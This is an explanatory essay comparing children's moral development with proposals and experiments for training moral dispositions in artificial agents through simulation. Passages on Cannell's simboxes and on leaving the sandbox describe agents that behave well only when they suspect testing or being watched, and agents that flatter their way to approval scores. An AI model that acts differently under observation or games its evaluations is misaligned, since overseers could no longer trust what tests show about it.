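# How quickly artificial agents could acquire moral dispositions through simulated learning

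## What moral dispositions are and how children acquire them

Moral learning in artificial agents is how computer systems that choose and carry out actions come to behave honestly, fairly and considerately. How long this takes is an open question. Children need years, but a computer can run an artificial agent through large numbers of invented situations in days, so some writers expect machines to acquire moral character far faster than people. Others think that nobody can hurry this kind of learning, or that language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, take most of their morality from human writing before any simulation begins. Judging between these views requires knowing what it means to acquire a moral character and how children, the best-studied case, do it.

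A moral disposition is a stable tendency to notice what matters morally and to act on it across many kinds of situation. It differs from moral knowledge, which is the ability to say or judge what is right, and from doing the right thing on one occasion. Suppose a woman finds a wallet on an empty street, with cash and an address inside, and walks twenty minutes to return it, though nobody saw her pick it up. Most people would credit her with a moral disposition as well as moral knowledge, which many thieves also have. Returning the wallet doesn't by itself require such a disposition, since someone else might do it because he had noticed a camera or hoped for a reward.

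Returning one lost wallet is weak evidence that a person tends to be honest. Better evidence would be honesty in very different situations, such as when a cashier gives her too much change or she is tempted to invent a figure for a late report. In some of these situations, being honest should require her to give something up. Some should also come without any hint that honesty is at stake, because noticing this is part of the tendency, and an examiner who asks her what the right thing to do would be has already pointed it out. The pattern should also still be there a year later. People meet this standard only to a degree, and children, whose conduct varies a good deal from setting to setting, meet it less fully than adults. The standard is fair for machines too, and much of it concerns what machine learning researchers call generalization, which means applying a lesson to situations unlike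 those in training.

Moral knowledge and moral conduct are loosely related. The psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies in 1980 and found a relationship overall, as Crain (1985) reports in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*. But Blasi thought other variables were needed to explain it, including how strongly a person feels the need to act as he thinks. So a learner that gives excellent answers about right and wrong has shown only part of what the wallet case requires.

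### How artificial agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, a program scores the results with a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. One complete run through a situation is called an episode. An agent may go through millions of episodes, since a computer can run many copies of a game at once. Someone has to write the rule that assigns the reward, and the agent learns to do whatever that rule actually rewards, which may differ from what its author intended.

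Language models begin with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model reads human text and learns to predict each next token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word. After every guess, the training procedure compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make a better guess more likely next time. The text includes novels, court rulings and advice columns, so predicting it well requires a lot of information about what people praise and condemn. The later stages, called post-training, shape how the pretrained model behaves. Developers typically show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, with rewards that depend on ratings from humans or another model. Post-training relies heavily on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

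Simulated learning can occur at any of these stages. It is learning from situations that a computer produces, such as game worlds, simulated partners or written dilemmas, rather than from life among people. Its speed has two separate measures. Calendar time is the hours, days or years that pass outside the simulation during learning. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given standard. An agent that needs a million episodes and finishes them overnight learns quickly in calendar time but is very sample-inefficient. A child may well take years but need far less experience.

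### The first four years

Newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry, according to Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) in *Moral Development*, and concern for others' distress grows over the next two years. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, thinks babies learn to cry at the sound of crying because they hear themselves cry while distressed and come to link the sound with the feeling. Heyes cites a 1971 experiment in which newborns cried more at recordings of their own crying than at another newborn's, and less at a six-month-old's cries than at a newborn's. If the response came from inborn concern for others, newborns should cry more at another baby's cries than at their own, and as much at an older baby's cries as at a younger one's.

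The most famous claim about infants is that they prefer helpful agents. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies of six to ten months a red circle with googly eyes that twice failed to climb a slope. On the third attempt, either a yellow triangle joined the circle and both went up, or a blue square joined it and both went down. When experimenters held out the two shapes afterwards, the babies more often reached for the triangle. According to Heyes, it took five years for anyone to notice a flaw in the experiment. The helping scene ended with an attractive bounce at the top and the hindering scene with a collision at the bottom, so a baby could have preferred the triangle without understanding helping. By 2018 other researchers had found the preference in only 37 percent of their experiments.

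Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues (2025) then ran a coordinated replication, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, with dozens of laboratories and hundreds of infants. They found evidence against the preference in the hill scenario and concluded that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, absent, or later to develop. Hamlin was a co-author, so it is hard to blame the failure on researchers hostile to the original finding.

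The question is still open. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested 141 infants online with a different show, in which a puppet loses its ball and another puppet returns it or takes it away. The infants looked more at consistent helpers than at consistent hinderers. When a puppet acted out of character on the last of five occasions, only one of the planned analyses still showed a preference, and when the odd act came first, none did. Woo and colleagues also cite pooled estimates that show a general preference for helpful characters despite the failed replications. Read cautiously, the evidence suggests that babies under one year old probably do favor helpers in some set-ups, but lose track of who is helpful when characters behave inconsistently.

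Even a well-established finding of this kind would concern how infants respond to others, not how they themselves behave. Dahl and Srinivasan note that around their first birthday, infants increasingly both help and hit people, and that their families react strongly to both. By their second birthday, most children sometimes try to comfort a person in distress.

A larger change comes in the third year, when children begin to protest if one puppet destroys another's property, try to share things fairly, and show guilt. They also begin to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, such as a school's rule about uniforms, which hold only as long as custom or authority supports them. Moral rules don't depend on either. Researchers test whether children understand this by asking if hitting would be all right in a place that had no rule against it, or if an adult had allowed it. Three- and four-year-olds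 typically answer that it would still be wrong because hitting causes harm. Children therefore have a core of moral knowledge at an age when few parents would call them reliably honest or considerate.

### From childhood into the thirties

Moral reasoning keeps changing long after that. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist, found in the 1930s that children under ten or eleven mostly judged an act by the damage it did. They thought a boy who broke fifteen cups while trying to help his mother was worse than a boy who broke one while trying to steal cookies. Older children judged by the motive. Lawrence Kohlberg, an American who built on Piaget's work, interviewed children and adolescents about harder cases. In the best known, a man called Heinz steals a drug that might save his dying wife because he cannot afford it. Kohlberg scored the reasons children gave for their answers and cared little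 whether they approved of the theft.

Kohlberg sorted the reasons people gave for their moral judgments into six stages. At stage 1 a child appeals to authority and punishment, and at stage 2 to self-interest and fair exchange. At stage 3 people appeal to good motives and to what family and community expect of them, and at stage 4 to law, duty and the order of society as a whole. At stage 5 they ask what rights and democratic procedures any good society would need, and at stage 6 they reason from universal principles of justice. Kohlberg later dropped stage 6 from his scoring manual because he could find nobody who consistently reasoned that way and could not distinguish it from stage 5 in his interviews.

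The main evidence on how quickly moral reasoning develops comes from a twenty-year study that Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues published in 1983. Kohlberg started in the 1950s with 72 boys aged 10, 13 and 16 from middle- and lower-class families in Chicago, and the team returned to members of the group every three or four years. They developed a new scoring manual using seven of the boys, then tested the theory on 51 others. None of the 51 skipped a stage, Crain reports, and about 6 percent showed signs of slipping back. About two thirds of the time, a person's answers to nine dilemmas fell at his dominant stage. Stage 4 did not become dominant until the subjects were in their twenties and thirties. Stage 5 first appeared in the mid-twenties and never became common. *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook graph of the same data, shows stages 1 and 2 dropping sharply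 in early adolescence while stage 3 rises and then declines.

Four further longitudinal studies by other researchers found much the same order, though in two of them up to 15 percent of the subjects regressed. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, had 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students rank statements typical of the different stages by moral sophistication. The rankings supported Kohlberg's sequence.

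The evidence for the timing of the stages is weaker. Under Kohlberg's earlier scoring, stage 4 was dominant by age 16. After two studies in which some people appeared to skip stages or regress, he revised the scoring manual to require clearer evidence of the higher stages. The estimated age of reaching stage 4 then rose by about a decade. The new manual may well be better, but the size of this change shows that any comparison between a machine's moral growth and a human's depends heavily on how the human stages are scored.

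The objection to Kohlberg's scale that matters most for speed is that it may underestimate young children. Kohlberg and Piaget held that young children confuse morality with convention, so that wrong means roughly whatever adults forbid. Elliot Turiel and later researchers challenged this, and the preschoolers who condemn hitting even where adults permit it are hard to reconcile with stage 1. Perhaps the Heinz interview is too difficult for them, since a child may understand that hurting people is wrong and still struggle to discuss theft, patents and a dying wife. The top of the scale is also disputed, because adults in isolated villages rarely reason beyond stage 3. Kohlberg thought that care and empathy work well enough in face-to-face communities and that nothing there pushes people further. Another possible explanation is that the scale favors people who are used to talking about laws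 and institutions. Psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt, who trace moral judgment to quick emotional intuitions, doubt that reasoning is central to it.

The stages measure how people justify a choice. Someone can reason at stage 4 and still keep a wallet they found. The twenty-year study is therefore evidence that one sophisticated kind of moral knowledge matures slowly, but it does not settle much about how quickly dispositions develop.

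Moral development is slow partly because children take time to accumulate ideas and facts. Dahl and Srinivasan describe three sources of change after the preschool years. Young people take on new concerns, such as political rights. They get better at weighing competing considerations, and accept that it is sometimes all right to share unequally. They also learn more about the world, so an adolescent who recognizes structural causes of inequality may come to support redistribution more. A learner with faster access to information could presumably speed up this third change, though not necessarily the other two.

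Teaching can slightly speed up the development of moral reasoning. Moshe Blatt, a student of Kohlberg's, led twelve weekly discussions in which sixth graders argued about moral dilemmas, and he encouraged arguments one stage above those of most of the class. More than half the students moved up a full stage. Later attempts, some with longer courses or other age groups, usually produced gains of a third of a stage or less, still more than the control groups gained. An earlier experiment by Turiel found that listening to adults' moral judgments had only a slight effect. Kohlberg and his colleagues also tried to change a whole group, in a democratic high school program. After a year, students who had at first treated a theft as the victim's bad luck treated it as a breach of trust that concerned everyone. These gains were modest for months of work, and were mostly in what students said about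 right and wrong.

### Where the learning comes from

Researchers disagree about what drives this development. Nativists hold that evolution gave humans a moral sense because it made large-scale cooperation possible, and that upbringing fills in the details. They have different views of what people inherit, including specific rules (such as a ban on sex between siblings), broad categories such as harm and fairness, and a readiness to tell moral norms from conventional ones. Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues that the field is biased toward nativism, and that researchers too often infer that a behavior is inborn because it appears early in life, even though infants are prodigious learners. One-year-olds help strangers, and three-year-olds split a reward equally with a partner, but they could have learned to do both.

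Another source is direct experience. A toddler who bites a playmate learns, without being taught, that biting makes people scream. *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* cites a study in which babies of 12 to 15 months with at least one sibling had stronger expectations of fair sharing than babies without, perhaps because they had seen more sharing. Emotional reactions can also change quickly. In an experiment that Heyes describes, adults playing a game saw another person grimace while they themselves were smiling, or the reverse, only sixteen times. Afterwards they were more likely than other people to smile at a grimace, though a facial reaction is far from a settled disposition to cruelty.

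Parents also correct their children. *Prosocial development* (1983) linked more advanced moral reasoning at ages four to eight with having a mother who was neither authoritarian nor punitive. This is a correlation, and easygoing mothers may have children who are easier to reason with. Heyes adds that correction need not be deliberate. An adult who stiffens when a child lies gives the child a clue to the norm against lying.

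This is part of Heyes's broader distinction between learning about people and learning from them. A child learns to recognize faces by looking at them, whether or not the people she sees are good at recognizing faces themselves. But to learn to read aloud, she has to hear the words from somebody who can already read. A competence passes from one person to another only in the second case, and Heyes reserves the word "culture" for what people inherit in this way. Culture can include solutions that nobody would find alone. For example, West African cooks know how to scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, until it is safe to eat. A novice working by trial and error would almost certainly die before discovering the method. If some moral norms are like the manioc recipe, no amount of personal experience would reliably produce them.

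Constructivists such as Piaget, Kohlberg and Turiel hold that children develop moral dispositions mainly through their own thinking. Children argue with siblings and friends, encounter objections, and work out views that they neither inherited nor copied. This account helps explain moral change across generations, such as when societies that once accepted slavery came to prohibit it. Nativists and researchers who study parental influence have rarely tried to explain how young people come to reject their elders' beliefs.

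How artificial agents could acquire moral dispositions depends heavily on which of these mechanisms matters most. Agents have no evolutionary past like ours, so if innate preparation matters most, designers would have to supply a substitute for it, and the number of episodes an agent can run per day would be a poor guide to how quickly it could learn. Simulation should help most with direct experience, provided the simulated people react to harm and unfairness roughly as real people do. Learning from correction and culture depends on the teacher. If a simulated partner frowns at random, or for reasons unrelated to any norm, the agent can learn about the partner's behavior but not about morality. Human writing, by contrast, constantly reveals the norms of the people who wrote it. If constructivists are right, the agent also needs objections that force it to revise its views, and a stock of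 correct answers would be a poor substitute for them.

Research on children has not yet established how much different sources contribute to their morality. Heyes reviewed research on moral psychology to find out whether morality is a cultural inheritance in her sense, and concluded that she could not yet tell. She thinks computer models and laboratory experiments can show how someone could learn morality. To find out how children actually learn it, researchers would also have to observe what opportunities for learning children have in everyday life.

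## The view that simulation can shorten a moral upbringing

If children become moral mainly through experience, a computer might be able to give an artificial agent similar experience much faster. The argument is that people learn to notice and respond to what matters morally by dealing with others, and a computer can simulate such dealings. It can run many simulations at once, run some of them faster than real time, and replay a situation with one detail changed. Developers can then copy whatever one agent learns into all the others. An agent could therefore acquire in weeks the dispositions that people take decades to acquire. The writers who support parts of this argument have doubts about other parts, including doubts about speed.

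### Turing's child machine

In a paper on whether machines can think, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered how to program a computer that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He thought the program would need at most about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write it. He therefore suggested programming a child's mind instead, which he hoped would be mostly blank, and then educating it.

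Turing wrote that an experimenter should be able to "speed it up", referring to the search for a good child machine rather than to the machine's education. The experimenter would build one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Evolution does something similar through mutation and natural selection, but an experimenter can work out why a machine failed and change the right thing. Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He knew that computer parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated the difference as a margin to cover losses of speed elsewhere.

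Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward. If a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the pupil receives no more information than the number of those signals. Turing imagined a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text and being hit for every wrong guess. By the same reasoning, the pass-or-fail results of a million episodes give an agent at most a million bits about what its teacher wants, roughly the content of 20,000 words of plain text. Graded scores carry more information, and the agent also learns from what it observes in the simulation, but observing how a world works does not by itself show what the teacher approves of. A large number of episodes may therefore provide much less moral instruction than one would expect. Turing proposed adding a second channel, such as a simple language for giving orders, which would greatly reduce the number of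 rewards needed.

### Learning ethics by general means

Railton (2020), a philosopher at the University of Michigan, tries to explain how a child learns right from wrong, which Turing did not do. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, he starts with language. Babies get little explicit instruction in it, but they hear a great deal of speech, form expectations about what comes next, and notice when they are wrong. Railton thinks they learn about people in the same way. The people around a baby matter more to her than anything else there, and she can't predict them well without some idea of what they want. By nine months, infants can infer a person's goal from the person's behavior.

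To predict people better, a child also has to look beyond her own point of view. To anticipate what her father will do, she has to represent what he knows and wants, which may differ from her own knowledge and wishes. Railton calls such representations non-egocentric. They are close to moral ones, because judging an action fairly also requires understanding how much it matters to somebody else. On this account a child needs a capacity for learning, curiosity, and a default willingness to trust and cooperate, rather than a special moral faculty. She has to trust people by default because she can find out whether they are reliable only by relying on them.

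Some of Railton's evidence comes from polling students in his ethics lectures on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody intervenes. About 80 percent would divert it onto a sidetrack where it kills one person, but about 75 percent would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. One popular explanation is that people recoil from using physical force on someone close to them, so Railton also tried variants without force. In one, you beckon to a man across the track, who steps in front of the trolley and stops it with his body, and 60 to 70 percent of the students said not to beckon. In another, you wave the five workers out of the way, but a sixth man follows the same signal onto the track and dies, and 70 to 90 percent said to wave.

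The students also said they would trust a roommate less if they learned that he had pushed or beckoned, but most would trust him about the same if he had diverted the trolley or waved. Railton infers that people judge an act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it, using what they have learned about people over years. He calls the polls only suggestive. The students may have trusted the roommate less simply because they had already decided that he acted wrongly.

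Railton proposes that artificial agents could learn in similar ways. They could watch many hours of human behavior and try to predict the next second, then the next minute. They could serve as apprentices, and self-driving cars could learn when to give way in a crowded parking lot. He also imagines cars pooling their driving data, which is the closest he comes to copying one agent's lessons into the rest. But he doesn't estimate how fast any of this would go, and he writes of how artificial ethical learning might proceed, "Here I have no expertise." Most of his examples also involve machines learning among real people. He gives much more support to the claim that morality is learned than to the claim that simulation can teach it.

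The main objection to Railton's account is that understanding people is different from caring about them. A good swindler predicts his victims well. Railton answers that manipulative people can exploit a cooperative community but could not build or sustain one, and that the communities best at solving problems together are the least selfish. This seems right about communities, but it does not rule out a capable individual who lives off everyone else's cooperation. Railton says that an artificial system could do without human feelings if it gave other people's goals intrinsic weight in its decisions, but practice at prediction would not obviously supply that weight.

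### Growing up in a simulated society

The programmer Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, proposes that developers test designs for human-level agents in "simboxes", simulated societies sealed off from the outside world. The agents would be born there, grow up, and cooperate or compete to survive. The simplest simbox might be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones would look more like elaborate video games.

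Each agent would start out selfish, driven first by empowerment, or control over its own future. The usual measure is the mutual information between an agent's actions and what it later observes, which is roughly how much its choices determine what happens to it. An agent in a room with four jammed doors has no empowerment, because every choice leads to the same result. If the doors open onto four different rooms, it has two bits of empowerment, enough to pick one of four options. An agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to explore, to learn skills, and to understand the other agents who affect its prospects.

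Like Railton, Cannell expects an agent in the right social surroundings to learn what others want more or less automatically. He thinks the difficulty is connecting that knowledge to the agent's own motives. He suggests that brains solve similar problems by pairing a crude inborn circuit with a better one that is learned. A newborn's face detector responds to a pattern about as simple as a smiley, but it reacts to real faces often enough to become linked with the sophisticated face recognition that develops later. Developers could raise a first generation of agents, find the part of the network that represents other agents' interests, and build a trimmed copy into the next generation as its inborn guide. As those agents matured, concern for others would gradually replace the drive for empowerment.

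Cannell admits that timing the shift to altruism is tricky. An agent that becomes altruistic too early may learn too little about the world and the others in it, while one that does so too late may already be powerful and selfish. He notes that Franzmeyer and colleagues had made agents help others by increasing the others' empowerment, but only in simple environments where the problem of connecting knowledge to motive does not arise.

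To measure altruism, designers would steer agents into situations where interests conflict and the agents' choices matter a good deal to others. Panels of human judges would score the agents' actions, and narrower AI systems would learn to predict those scores so the method could cover far more cases. The judges could also inspect the agents' thoughts. Cannell expects scores to fluctuate during development, as they would for children, so he wants many evaluations of each design.

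In the last test, an agent that has won supreme magical power in its world must choose between two spells. One revives all the other agents and gives them lasting power, but kills the winner. The other gives the winner permanent power, to everyone else's detriment. Developers could also take the losers, including the dead, out of several such worlds and ask them which winner's world they would like to be revived in. This resembles a method in economics that judges a decision by how much better or worse off it leaves everyone except the person who made it.

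All of this depends on the agents not knowing they are in a simulation. An agent that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well whatever its motives. For the same reason, the agents never see the judges' scores, so they cannot learn to please the judges. Cannell would also keep computers, and even the concept of computation, out of these worlds and use magic in place of technology.

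Religion would cause trouble too, since an agent that expects reward or punishment after death also believes its life is a test. Cannell finds such beliefs in many human cultures, so he thinks designers would have to write their worlds' philosophies carefully. His more encouraging examples are Confucianism, in which the afterlife mattered little, and some Greek philosophers.

This secrecy limits which agents developers can test. Cannell says they should not attempt the test with a capable agent that has absorbed much of the internet, which rules out starting from a language model trained on human writing. The simulated societies also have to be large and varied enough to reveal the dispositions being tested. A simulated village may be enough to expose an agent that enjoys cruelty, but it would reveal little about how the agent treats strangers or rival groups.

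### How fast copies could learn

Cannell's hardware estimates are more cautious than the general argument for speed. He expects an early human-level agent to need between 100 and 1,000 high-end graphics processors, the chips developers use to train most AI systems. A cluster of 1,000 could run 100 to 1,000 agents in real time or faster, but only if the agents shared most of their skills, concepts and memories.

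The bottleneck is memory. Cannell estimates that the connections of a brain-sized network take up about 10 terabytes, and the passing mental activity of one agent 10 to 100 gigabytes. A thousand agents with separate connections would need 10,000 terabytes for the connections alone, while a thousand sharing one set would need 20 to 110 terabytes in total. These estimates date from 2022 and describe a kind of agent nobody had built, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

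He doubts that a single brain-sized mind could run much faster than real time. A 2022 graphics processor could do about a thousand calculations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, so it worked efficiently only when it reused each fetched number many times. Running the same network for many agents at once allows this reuse, so the hardware is better suited to simulating many lives in parallel than to speeding up one.

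The large gain comes from copying. An organization with 100 copies of one mind could put each copy in a separate world, and Cannell says the agents would then learn almost 100 times faster than expected. He suggests this might happen while they sleep. Brains appear to retrain themselves at night on the day's experiences, and an agent could retrain on the experiences of all its copies, perhaps perceiving some of them as dreams. Cannell lists the faster learning as a loss of realism in the test, but for anyone who wants to shorten a moral upbringing, the speedup is the proposal's main attraction.

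A hundred copies living for ten weeks would gather about nineteen years of experience. But no copy would have kept a promise for a year or seen what a lie does to a long friendship. Cannell wants simulations that can approximate long stretches of time with little computation, which could let designers skip ahead and show the agent how things turned out. It is uncertain whether seeing the outcome would teach as much as living through the years. Pooling experience probably works best for lessons that come quickly and vary a lot between situations, such as recognizing when a joke has hurt someone.

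Sharing so much also makes the agents alike. Cannell warns that too much compression would produce a hive mind and leave many possible ways of thinking unexplored. Near-identical agents would provide little of the disagreement that Piaget and Kohlberg considered essential, which is one reason to place the copies in different worlds. Mistaken lessons would also spread among the copies as easily as good ones.

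Cannell gives a much higher speed in a footnote, for a different kind of learning. He calculates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, read the equivalent of 5,000 years of human experience in a few months, or about 10,000 times faster than real time. His inputs work out to a little over 3,000 years, though this hardly changes the point. But GPT-3 was reading text and had no companions to help or harm, and Cannell himself compares it to one impaired part of a brain.

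### Human teachers in game worlds

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) also want agents to learn ethics through experience, but with people present throughout. Their project, OpenCog, was an open-source attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software with broad abilities like a human's. They planned to let OpenCog control characters in a game world where human players would teach it. The teachers would praise or reproach the agent and explain why, and the agent would also watch how they treated other people. It would repeat this in different games and robot bodies to learn what the situations had in common.

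Goertzel and Pitt want the lessons to follow a developmental order. An agent that has not yet learned to share with its peers would gain little from a lecture on justice. They use a scheme that Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj published in 2008, which combines Kohlberg's work on justice with Carol Gilligan's on empathy and relationships. A "pre-ethical" agent shows empathy only erratically. At the conventional stage, it understands the golden rule and basic fairness, and empathizes most with those who resemble it. A mature agent uses reason to extend its empathy to unfamiliar people and to decide when to act on it. At the highest, "enlightened" stage, it gives up moral certainty and stays open to changing even its deepest beliefs. The scheme attaches no ages or durations to these stages. If a learner has to finish one stage before it can benefit from the next, more computing power would shorten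 the sequence only by shortening individual stages.

This plan saves time by using many teachers. An agent that controls characters in a popular online world could receive moral training from a wide variety of people in parallel. These people would still talk and react at human speed, and somebody would have to judge the quality of their feedback. Goertzel and Pitt suggest giving more weight to people's reactions to well-accepted characters, and measuring acceptance by signs such as how often other players seek a character out again. But a character that charmed and flattered players would also do well on that measure. The agent would also start with a goal of winning its teacher's approval, the kind of motive that Cannell's sealed worlds are meant to exclude. Goertzel and Pitt want teachers to explain their judgments and agents to question inconsistencies in what their teachers do, which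 may help, but they claim only to improve the odds of a good outcome.

Goertzel and Pitt also advise going slowly with self-improvement. An AGI that understood its own program might rewrite it to become more intelligent, then use its new intelligence to improve the program again. They want plenty of human involvement in the early rounds, and they want the system to have a built-in motive to consult others before it changes itself. They accept that this may slow its improvement. Their advice concerns gains in intelligence rather than moral lessons, but a system that rewrites itself faster than people can follow could also lose the values people taught it. They point out that their approach is almost the opposite of confining an AGI to a sealed environment.

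### Leaving the sandbox

An agent that behaves well in a simulation may still behave badly outside it. The real world contains people, technologies and temptations that the simulation left out, and the agent may have learned a rule that works only there. More contact with people, as Goertzel and Pitt recommend, makes training more like the real world but gives the agent more opportunity to behave well only because people are watching.

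Cannell replies that agents who don't know they are being tested have no reason to fake good behavior, and that repeated tests in increasingly complex worlds would show how a design behaves as its intelligence grows. He compares this to engineers testing cars and nuclear weapons in simulation. But engineers can check a simulated car crash against real ones, while nobody could check a simulated society of human-level agents this way until at least one agent had left the simulation.

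Cannell's safety measures also limit what a simulation can show about an agent's later behavior. He argues that a simbox agent would be fairly harmless because it would know so little, and that even a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE could at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato. The agent that eventually went to work in the modern world would know far more and could do far more damage, so its good behavior as a villager would be only indirect evidence of how it would behave there.

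The agent that learns in simulation would usually not be the final agent. Cannell restricts what leaves a simbox, often to little more than test scores, and allows full transfer only when the expected benefit clearly outweighs the risk. The usual result is a tested design, and he budgets for one more training run outside the simbox. The new agent would still need its own upbringing, because it would have to acquire its dispositions during that run. Simulation used this way speeds up the search for a good design, which is also where Turing hoped to save time.

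## What agents have learned from reward in simulated moral situations

Researchers have trained agents with moral rewards in far smaller worlds than the ones Cannell proposes. Some consist of a single two-player game, and others are text adventures from the 1980s, grids with a runaway trolley, or lists of written dilemmas. Because these worlds are so simple, their designers can state exactly what they rewarded and for how long, though it is harder to work out what the agents learned.

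### How a penalty makes cooperation pay

To give reinforcement learning a moral aim, designers add points for right actions or subtract them for wrong ones. In tabular Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, the agent keeps a table with a number for each action in each situation. The number estimates how much reward will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After every move the training procedure corrects it:

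new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate and γ sets how much future rewards count. The agent acts at random at first and gradually settles on the actions with the highest estimated values. With a learning rate of 0.01, each experience closes 1 percent of the gap between what the agent expected and what it got, so closing half the gap takes about 70 repetitions. Small steps prevent one unusual result from overturning everything else the agent has learned, but they also slow learning. Toddlers presumably need fewer than 70 repetitions to learn that biting makes people scream.

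The prisoner's dilemma is a standard game for studying trust. Two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or defect, without talking. Each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score less if both defect than if both cooperate. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used a repeated version. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. One of their rewards combines these payoffs with a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. The agent's reward then works out as follows:

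| Partner's last move | Partner's move now | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperates | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Cooperated | Defects | 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Defected | Cooperates | 3 | 4 |
| Defected | Defects | 0 | 1 |

In any single round of this game, defecting earns one extra point, so a penalty above 1 for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated makes cooperating the better choice. If the partner has just defected, there is no penalty, and defecting is better.

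A purely selfish agent could behave the same way. If its partner starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move, steady cooperation earns the agent 30 points over ten rounds and steady defection only 13, so an agent with no moral reward still has good reason to cooperate. Watching the two agents play this partner would not show which one had learned to avoid betrayal and which had only learned that betrayal lowers its score.

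### Five moral rewards

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023), compared several ways of turning moral theories into rewards. Its payoffs were slightly different: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 4 for the defector and 1 for the cooperator. The utilitarian agent counts everyone's payoff. The deontological agent has a duty not to betray a cooperator. The other three agents represent virtues. In the table, a is the agent's own payoff in a round and b is its partner's. The last column shows what each reward favors within a single round.

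| Agent | Reward for each round | What the reward favors |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | a + b | Cooperating, which always adds 1 to the total |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 | Cooperating after cooperation, no preference after defection |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between a and b) ÷ (a + b) | Making the same move as the partner, which earns 1 instead of 0.4 |
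| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | Cooperating with anyone |
| Mixed | Half equality, half kindness, each on a scale from 0 to 1 | Cooperating with anyone |

Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds in each of 100 runs. By the end of every run, the utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents cooperated with every partner in the prisoner's dilemma, including a selfish agent that exploited them. This is partly because the utilitarian, kind and mixed agents' reward formulas favor cooperation whatever the partner does. The deontological agent's reward leaves out its own payoffs, so it has nothing to gain by defending itself.

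The equality agent defended itself against selfish partners, but it ended up in mutual defection in half its runs against a copy of itself. Its reward formula gives mutual defection the maximum score because both players receive the same payoff. The agent also exploited the other moral agents in 15 to 20 percent of runs. With longer training it slowly came to cooperate as well, so a designer who stopped at 10,000 rounds would have drawn the wrong conclusion about it.

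The agents' behavior also depended heavily on the game. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by cooperating, and the only reason to defect is fear that the other will. Selfish agents reached mutual cooperation with the utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents in more than 55 percent of runs of this game, though they had learned to defect every time in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation in a single game is therefore poor evidence that an agent is concerned for others.

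These agents acquired a preference about moves in a game, which is much less than a moral disposition. An agent sees only what both players did in the previous round, which gives four possible situations with two actions in each, so everything it learns fits in eight numbers. It doesn't have to notice that somebody might get hurt, because it always faces the same dilemma with the same two options. Tennant and colleagues also started each game with an empty table of these numbers, so the results don't show an agent applying a lesson from one game to another. The woman who returned the wallet would have to apply what she had learned whenever honesty came up in an unfamiliar form.

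### Virtues as adjustable numbers

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) built BridgeWorld, a simulation that puts agents in several kinds of moral situation. Each day, 100 agents leave a central island and cross a bridge to look for food, which grows on one of four outer islands and regularly moves. Agents fall into the water on one crossing in ten. A fallen agent survives only if another agent that crossed the same bridge that day rescues it, and a failed rescue kills both. Agents can also ask each other where the food is, and beg from each other. More agents die if everyone acts selfishly, which makes this a tragedy of the commons.

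Each agent has three virtues, courage, generosity and honesty, each represented by a number between −1 and +1. An agent shares food with a beggar if its generosity is above zero and refuses if it is below. Honesty works similarly for questions about food. Each accident has a current of random strength on the same scale, and an agent attempts a rescue only if its courage exceeds that strength. An agent with courage of 0.5 therefore responds to about three quarters of accidents. In the strongest current it would enter, the rescue succeeds only about one time in four. Following Aristotle, Stenseke treats courage as a mean between cowardice and recklessness.

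Whenever an agent responds to another, the program checks whether the response raised or lowered the agent's own score, and moves the number for the relevant virtue by 0.1. For example, if others praise an agent for sharing, its generosity rises. At that rate, about twenty consistent lessons would move a virtue from one extreme to the other, so an agent's character can change very quickly by human standards.

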